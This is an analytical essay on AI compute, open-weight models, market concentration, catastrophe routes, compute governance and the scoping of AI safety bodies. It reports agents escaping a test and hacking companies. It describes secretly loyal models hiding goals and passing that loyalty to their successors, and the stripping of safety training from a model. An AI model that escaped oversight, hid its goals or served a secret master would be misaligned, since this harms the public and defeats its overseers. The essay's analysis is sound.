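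The sixfold figure is very uncertain because the three Llama families gave quite different values of k. The full range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain each year, so after three years the model could cost anywhere from the original $100 million down to $800.

Running a model gets cheaper too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price of running open-weight models about 3.2-fold a year (90% range 1.5 to 6.8), at a fixed score on a set of science questions.

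In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published rare data on what it takes to train the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the count includes the later rounds of training. Since the claim covers only most of the models, the largest, such as Mythos 5, may have used more.

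An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 H100s. Quite a few companies could afford that. Anthropic, with roughly 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could have done it in two and a half days if it had stopped all other work.

In Kaplan's data, models also improved without better pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The scores rose because Anthropic had improved the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Radar Digital cautions that the scores come from tests with different settings.

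### Why the leaders stay ahead

The leading developers benefit from better algorithms as well. If a leader and a follower use the same algorithms, b is the same for both, and the difference in capability is k ln(F₁/F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are their respective training compute. A rise in b improves both models but leaves this difference unchanged. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower stays 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, behind. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the follower stays about eight months behind even as last year's capability gets cheaper.

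Small developers may not get the full benefit of new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little or do harm in small training runs, and help more as runs grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. This is a bigger problem for a university than for a company like DeepSeek, whose training runs are already large.

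Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to L^0.55 × R^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and R is research compute. A laboratory with the same research labour as the leader but a tenth of the research compute would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the leader's speed. The exponents are rough, but two leading developers also give compute a large role. Kaplan considers it possibly the most important resource for AI research. OpenAI attributes its unusually fast pretraining gains in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

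Followers can avoid some of this cost by reading about techniques that already work, training on answers from the leaders' models, or hiring people who know what the leaders did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far, if they couldn't learn from them.

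### What happened after DeepSeek's R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, investors had to judge how cheaper AI would affect demand for chips. R1 was an open-weight model that reasoned through intermediate steps before answering, and it came four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store and that Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20%.

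The fall made sense if developers would need far fewer chips. Others expected demand for chips to rise, citing the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. If the compute needed for each task falls to a sixth and people request ten times as many tasks, total compute use rises by two-thirds.

Total use of compute rose. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' capital spending grew by 70% in 2025 and that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. The five hyperscalers also owned a larger share of AI compute at the end of 2025 than in early 2024.

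These figures show that chips still mattered after R1 came out, and DeepSeek is now waiting for Huawei to make enough of them. The figures don't prove that cheaper models caused the boom, since companies had planned many of the data centres before R1's release.

R1 had a larger effect on who publishes strong models. Before its release, Meta's Llama models were the best-known open-weight models. By late 2025, Understanding AI judged that no American open-weight model was as good as the best Chinese ones.

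### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, got 4.4 months using METR's measure of task length, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

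Other estimates of the gap are higher. AISI estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The undated analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen.

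The trend in the gap between open and closed models is less clear than news coverage suggests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks one index and shows the gap shrinking from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025, when R1 came out. The two papers use different tests, and a single strong release can change the result.

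In the same week of November 2026, China's Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and France's Mistral released Large 4, both strong open-weight models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, though that one result doesn't mean Kimi matches Astra at everything.

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that customers can use. Developers, including Anthropic, have stronger models that they haven't released. The gap between what the leading developers have and what anyone can download is therefore larger than four months.

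### What it takes to run one

The gap is also larger for people who want to run a model on their own hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.56 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 of them just to hold the weights. Mozilla suggests serving the model on at least 64 accelerators. Renting 64 for a year at an illustrative $3 an hour each would cost about $1.7 million.

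Smaller models are much easier to run but less capable. In September 2026, the best open-weight model available as an online service was 3 points behind the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's index. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind. Most people who want to use the strongest open-weight model must therefore pay a data-centre operator to run it, although they can choose which one.

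### Who makes and downloads open models?

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. It covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Several of them work for Hugging Face, which gave them more precise records than the public ones.

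Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply, at first because thousands of people began adapting Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Among models created in the year to August 2025, individuals with no listed affiliation accounted for 33.8% of downloads, international and online groups for 23.8%, Chinese organisations for 17.1% and American ones for 15.8%.

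The ten leading developers' shares give an HHI of at least 460 for that year. No other developer had more than 2.2%, so the HHI can't be above about 570. Ownership of AI compute has an HHI of at least 1,154, which makes it at least twice as concentrated.

This makes open AI look more dispersed than it is. The most downloaded developer, with 16.4%, is lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models so that they need less memory. Crediting those downloads to the original developers would probably raise the index. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes the use of open models as "brutally concentrated" among a few of the many available.

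Downloads also don't measure use, because one copy may serve a million people or none. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many developers' models, closed models earned 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, yet by August 2026 eight of the ten models handling the most text were open-weight. The periods differ, but customers seem to use open models for large amounts of cheap work and pay much more for tasks that only the best closed models can do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive tasks.

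Open models have also become less transparent. Models whose developers disclosed the available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% by 2025. People can run and modify the other models, but they can't fully check what went into them or rebuild them from scratch.

### Does openness leave control of infrastructure untouched?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that people expect too much of openness. They accept that publishing a model can let others inspect, reuse and adapt it. But anyone who wants to build a large model, or offer one to many users, still needs chips, data, skilled labour and software frameworks, and a few large companies control much of this.

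They also argue that openness can strengthen those companies. Meta, for example, created PyTorch, a free framework that many AI developers use. When outsiders build with it, their work fits easily into Meta's systems, and Meta gains from improvements it didn't pay for.

Their argument is strongest for training and large-scale use. Even if Moonshot gives away Kimi's weights, whoever serves them still needs 64 accelerators. Publishing the weights may even bring cloud companies more business if it leads to a surge of new users who need chips.

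The argument that control stays concentrated is weaker for a customer deciding where to run a finished model. A hospital that uses a closed model can buy it only from the developer or the clouds the developer has chosen. If it uses an open-weight model, it can switch to any host with enough chips without having to test a new model. The hosts still own the infrastructure, but each has less power over the hospital.

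### Which kinds of control become weaker?

Publishing a model's weights weakens the power to withdraw it most of all. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a company running Kimi K2.7 on its own servers was unaffected. Publication also weakens the developer's rules, because users, including those who intend harm, can remove the model's safeguards. A developer can still keep its next model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025, after publishing many smaller ones.

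Government rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute become weaker as capable models take less compute to train. Anthropic once described 10^26 operations as a starting point for such rules, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some powerful models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 15 months, so the lower threshold would also go out of date quickly. backslashN worries that international agreements have the same weakness if they rely on monitoring large groups of chips.

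Neither trend takes chips away from their owners, who still decide who can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Chipmakers and governments can still restrict the owners' supply of chips. The leading developers and their chosen customers are also the only ones with access to each new capability for the first few months. The developers could try to extend that period by releasing models later, and ChinaTalk expects that this would also slow their Chinese rivals, who would have less to copy.

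## Could concentrated control cause a catastrophe, or help prevent one?

Even a few months of sole access to the most capable AI could let a small group do great harm. But a government may find it easier to supervise a few companies than thousands of people with copies of the same model.

Researchers use "catastrophe" for very different amounts of harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower threshold in a survey of experts, requiring more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

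The table breaks three possible routes to catastrophe into steps.

| Route | Step | Needs advanced AI? | Needs concentrated control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group seizes power | AI can replace soldiers, officials and engineers | yes | no |
| | AI runs enough of the armed forces | yes | no |
| | One person or a small group commands it | only if in secret | yes |
| | Nobody else can detect or stop them | no | yes |
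| People slowly lose influence | AI does most work better or more cheaply than people | yes | no |
| | Competition pushes companies and states to adopt it | no | no |
| | Governments stop depending on their citizens | yes | no |
| | People cannot reverse the change | no | no, but it makes this likelier |
| Many services fail together | Essential services rely on one supplier | no | yes |
| | The supplier fails, or someone attacks it | only for some attacks | no |
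| | The services have no working substitute | no | yes |
| | Society cannot recover in time | no | no |

A seizure of power needs both advanced AI and concentrated control. But people could lose influence even in a market with many small AI companies, and a shared failure could happen with ordinary software.

### A small group seizes power

Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than the best human experts could remove this check. A head of state could openly staff the army and government with AI systems that obey no one else. The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users while following one person's instructions. Or a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political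 strategy to themselves.

A secret loyalty could spread from one model to the next. An executive who had replaced human researchers with AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models would do the same to their successors, and an army might eventually use one of these to run its weapons. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to detect.

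Compute determines how many AI workers the plotters could have. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have enough compute for about 10^23 operations per second by 2030, and they cite estimates that a human brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between a million and 10 billion workers. The number is proportional to compute, so a rival with a hundredth of the company's compute could run between 10,000 and 100 million.

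The weakest step is getting control of enough armed force. A coup doesn't need the whole army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But such coups depend on other troops staying out of the way, and in mature democracies soldiers rarely join a coup or expect their colleagues to. AI agents can now take over a well-defended simulated network unaided, but that is little evidence that robots could replace infantry. Until they can, plotters will need human soldiers, who can refuse to take part.

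A rival with equally good AI could most easily stop the plotters. If one project were far ahead, no outsider would have the expertise to check its systems for secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that there is a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a four-month lead, which is about the current gap between open-weight and closed models, could be decisive.

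However, the number of leading projects may not shrink. Since 2020, more than twenty groups have trained models that were among the most expensive of their time, compared with four in the previous two decades. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this trend but think rising costs and government centralisation will more likely reduce the number.

They recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. They also want military AI to refuse illegal orders. If an army buys only AI that always obeys, it loses a protection against its own commanders. The recommendation that AI refuse illegal orders could be hard to reconcile with the September 2026 ruling for the Pentagon, in which the court accepted that a model trained to refuse some tasks could be a security risk.

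### People slowly lose influence

The second route does not require anyone to plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. In the United States, for example, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content, and people would have less money and leverage to object.

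Suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 in tax from wages and $20 from AI companies' profits. A repressive policy that cuts wages by a quarter costs the government $20 in tax. If the shares were reversed, the same policy would cost it $5. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government in the second position with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in where the money comes from.

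Breaking up large AI companies might not prevent this outcome, because its main cause is competition. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from military rivals. A monopoly could more easily keep people in charge. But a few very rich companies could lobby more effectively against any attempt to reverse the change.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. The essay's example is set in 2040, after manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and economic disruption have made one another worse for years.

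Both accounts are weakest at explaining why people would let this happen. Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) objects that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out opposition, which could slow or reverse the trend. People already resist in many ways, including lawsuits and competition cases. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

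Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline unlikely, but people could still lose the resulting conflict. A strike, for example, works only if the employer still needs the workers. Opposition is therefore likely to be most effective early, when the harm is also hardest to prove.

### Many services fail together

Suppose ten essential services each use a different AI supplier, and each supplier has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten services fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. If all ten use the same supplier, the chance is 1%. Both arrangements average one service failure every ten days, but with a single supplier all ten services fail at once.

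Real suppliers are less independent than this, because several may run on the same cloud or use the same software. A large supplier may also be more reliable than a small one. If the large supplier's daily chance of failure were 0.1%, each service would fail a tenth as often, though all ten would still fail together.

One failure can also cause others. Kasirzadeh compares AI systems to a power grid, where the loss of one station can overload the rest. An error in one system's output may get worse as other systems build on it. Shared systems can also help attackers. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one developer's AI designed most military systems, a few shared flaws might be enough to compromise most of them.

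The weakest step here is the assumption that recovery would fail. When Anthropic switched off its two best models in June 2026, customers could use other models, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks. An outage that cost the world $5 billion a day would reach the experts' $100 billion mark after 20 days. It would be much harder for an outage to kill a million people, because hospitals, water or food supplies would have to depend on the same supplier, with no substitute and no staff who could do the work by hand.

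### Why correction would have to fail

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that every step in an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe needs its own evidence. Showing that a system could fail doesn't show that the failure would spread, that nobody could stop it, or that society couldn't recover. Likewise, handing decisions to AI doesn't prove that people have lost power if they can still take those decisions back.

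A chain of plausible steps can be less likely than it sounds. If each of four steps has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. Even a monopoly (an HHI of 10,000) is not in itself evidence that the supplier would cause harm or that everyone else would be helpless.

Concentration is most dangerous when it makes failures harder to correct. For instance, the developer of a secretly loyal system might be the only organisation able to inspect it, or a failed supplier might have driven out every company that could have replaced it. An argument that concentration leads to catastrophe should identify how concentration would make correction harder.

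### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the average probability they gave to the catastrophic level, with 95% confidence intervals where the report's main text gives them.

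| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

Power centralisation had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.49 shared by the three highest risks. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. They expected precautions to reduce the chance of it causing a catastrophe by about two-fifths, compared with more than half for competitive dynamics. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that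 develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

However, the category is broad enough to include unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert worried about inequality could give the same answer as one worried about a coup. The study therefore gives little indication of which route the experts had in mind.

The percentages may also be too high. Specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and those most worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments estimated only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, though they were considering a much worse one, with a threshold such as 800 million deaths. The study's finding that specialists rank concentrated power alongside weapons is more reliable than its 18% estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

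The experts judged companies that provide compute, cloud services and data to be among the least vulnerable to AI's risks, and gave them less responsibility than they gave developers and governments. That seems too lenient for the owners of compute, who can withhold chips from a dangerous project. The experts may have given these ratings partly because the category also included companies that only supply data.

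### Why chips are useful to regulators

A regulator looking for dangerous AI projects can find large-scale training more easily than code or ideas, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4, probably over 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. Chips are also easy to count, and few companies make them.

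Sastry and colleagues propose using these properties in three ways. Governments could learn who is training large models by requiring cloud companies to report it or by keeping a register of chips. They could give more compute to useful work, such as research on defences. And they could enforce safety rules by making cloud companies cut off developers that break them. Ordinary computer users would hardly notice these measures, because AI chips for data centres made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

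One speculative proposal is to build chips that start a very large training run only after several parties have approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This would prevent one person from starting a dangerous project, but it would also give each party a veto over new AI. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, warn that companies could capture such controls and that hackers could seize a remote off switch.

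Compute controls also miss small dangerous models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold that some rules have used. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

These controls depend on there being few chipmakers and large, visible data centres. They don't require few AI developers, because a regulator could use the same register to follow twenty as easily as five. The argument for having few developers depends more on the risk of misuse. Every additional holder of a dangerous model might misuse it or let someone steal it, and publishing the weights gives it to everyone. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic called in summer 2026 for a crackdown on large-scale copying of models through their answers, but denied that it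 had ever sought a ban on open-weight models.

### The calls to slow down

Having few developers could also make it easier to slow AI development. Suppose two developers each gain 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains nothing and its rival gains 4. Each developer scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 point instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable agreement to slow down would solve it, but agreements are harder to reach in larger groups. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all of them would agree 66% of the time in a group of four and only 12% of the time in a group of twenty.

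In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown in AI development (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). The idea gained support after OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test and hacked at least two companies. OpenAI paused its own training because of the incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare.

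A week later, employees of several frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

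Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down and accept outside evaluations. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

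Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of customers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the subscribers object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own.

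American courts generally require proof of an agreement, and rivals can say similar things in public without making one. But the plaintiffs have identified a real danger, because companies that can agree to delay a product for safety can also do it for profit, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it is. The plaintiffs' alternative also has a weakness, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. The July statement described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

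Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and suggested that the government mediate such talks, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said companies need not wait for an exemption or a law. A waiver would make the talks legal but leave the terms to the companies. A public rule could also cover developers that weren't invited to the talks, and customers could challenge the rule.

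Three weeks before backing Amodei's call, Altman warned that fear of losing control of AI could lead people to give a few companies too much power. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reads this as a criticism of Amodei. The warning would apply equally to a slowdown that the four leading companies designed themselves.

### When fewer holders are safer

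Whether it is safer for few or many people to hold a dangerous capability depends largely on whether the other holders can stop someone who misuses it. Suppose n organisations have the capability, each has a 1% chance per year of trying to misuse it, and each of the others independently has a chance q of stopping the attempt. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − q)^(n−1))^n.

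| Organisations with the capability | Nobody can stop an attempt (q = 0) | Each of the others has a 50% chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.02% |

The first case resembles the release of an engineered virus. Once the virus is spreading, having the same AI doesn't help other people much, so it is safer if fewer people have it. The second case is more like an attempt to seize power, which rivals with similar AI could expose or resist. Hacking is somewhere in between, because defenders can use the same model but may not act in time.

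These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real value of q. The calculation also assumes that all the organisations are equally careful and independent. If the tenth is much more reckless than the first nine, adding it may increase the danger. If all ten rely on the same cloud company, that company could disable every defender at once.

A single holder can be safer than this calculation suggests if people without the capability can still restrain the holder. Courts, inspectors and employees who can refuse orders help, as long as the holder can't ignore or replace them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several independent organisations to have access to the most powerful systems, though they accept that developers will probably keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public. They advise governments against merging all frontier development into one project unless other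 risks make it necessary.

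## Should control and capability be analysed together or separately?

A government deciding how many organisations may hold a dangerous model needs to know about both capability and control. It could have separate teams study them independently, or have one team study both together. A compromise is to have separate teams measure capability and control, and then have one group weigh the findings together.

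### The case for keeping them apart

Combining a test score with a rating for control would make the test harder to repeat and could hide which problem needs fixing. Suppose an agency rates danger from capability and danger from control on a scale of 0 to 10 and publishes the average. A hacking system held by one well-supervised laboratory scores 9 for capability and 1 for control. A payroll program scores 1 for capability and 9 for control, because every hospital in the country depends on it and only one company supplies it. Both average 5, and multiplying the scores instead would give 9 for both. The hacking system needs tighter security and the payroll program needs a competitor, but readers couldn't tell that from the combined score.

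Analysing capability also takes different skills from analysing control. Staff who know how to attack real networks spent five months building AISI's hardest simulated network. Working out what Anthropic owes Amazon if it buys too little compute is a job for lawyers and accountants. Few people can do both, so few reviewers could check all of a combined report.

Technical findings may also be more credible if the people who produce them have no part in disputes over power. When the US government restricted Fable 5, it was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts, and it published no evidence. Outsiders couldn't tell how much the order was based on the model's abilities and how much on the dispute.

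Widening the meaning of "safety" can have a similar effect. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund objects to using one term for both threats to civilisation and the diversity of people in generated pictures. He calls this a "purposeful confusion of terms". People who share that view may start to distrust research on catastrophes too.

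### Where official bodies draw the line

When Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted it to study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. Under the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

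Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented this as a division of labour. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, he said that other parts of his department dealt with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. The announcement doesn't mention market power, which in Britain is mainly the responsibility of the competition regulator, the CMA.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias from AISI's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Dividing the work between AISI and other offices protects people only if those offices do their share. The CMA, for example, has moved slowly on cloud computing. Nothing suggests that AISI's narrower remit caused the delay, but a minister who read only AISI's reports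 would not have learned of it.

The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. The British government was becoming a partner of a company whose models its own institute tests. Whether this partnership could influence the tests is a question about control, which doesn't fit easily into the institute's remit because that focuses on weapons and crime.

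The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has narrowed in a similar way. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had a section on market concentration, which warned that a few companies might make more decisions centrally than ever before. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept the section. It warned that concentration could give a few large technology companies a lot of power over how AI develops, and that a fault in one widely used model could disrupt finance and healthcare.

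The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has no section on market concentration. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They name bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright among the topics they dropped, but not market concentration. India's technology minister says in a foreword that the edition covers concentration of power, but the table of contents lists only labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks.

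Bengio and colleagues still cover part of the subject in a chapter on why AI risks are hard to manage. They discuss the danger of many services relying on a few models, and add that even models from different developers may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. They also cover what developers keep secret and why the market may reward too little caution, since much of the harm from a careless release falls on people who never bought the product.

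Even a report confined to frontier capabilities needed some economics to explain how developers behave. The 2026 edition mostly leaves out the older editions' question of what a few companies could do with their power.

Bengio and colleagues refer readers with broader concerns to a United Nations panel that Bengio also co-chairs, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The 40-member panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. One section covers the difficulty of testing AI, and the next covers concentration, including several stages of the supply chain where a single company has at least 80% of the world market. The panel warns that this concentration could enable "authoritarian capture". It doesn't combine the two subjects into one score, and under its mandate it can't recommend policies.

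This broader scope has already drawn the panel into an argument about power. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's plans would strengthen the concentration its panel describes. That criticism is about the UN's plans for governing AI, and it doesn't show that anyone trusts the panel's technical findings less because they appear next to findings about companies.

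### The case for joining them

In 2023, as governments were setting their first priorities for AI safety, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate" (*AI safety on whose terms?*). They argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people, organisations and rules around it, could limit AI's dangers. A company exercises a kind of control when it decides which harms its staff will study. Lazar and Nelson pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

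A technical finding can be useful without an analysis of control. AISI's finding that two OpenAI models could take over a hardened network was purely technical, and anyone who defends a network should act on it, whoever owns OpenAI. But a government can't tell from this finding alone whether to worry more about criminals, a foreign state or OpenAI itself.

In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why testing a model can't settle how dangerous it is. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model isn't shown, so it could only refuse to write phishing emails by refusing to write any emails. The best defences, such as filters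 that scan incoming mail, are outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to blanket statements. Some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it, and choosing between them requires case-by-case judgement.

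Their argument supports joint analysis only indirectly. It shows that danger depends on context, which includes ownership but also email filters and the difficulty of getting laboratory equipment. They also want evaluators to keep testing what attackers could do with the best models, so that defenders get an early warning. AISI's simulated networks serve that purpose well, and evaluators can test a model on them without knowing who owns it.

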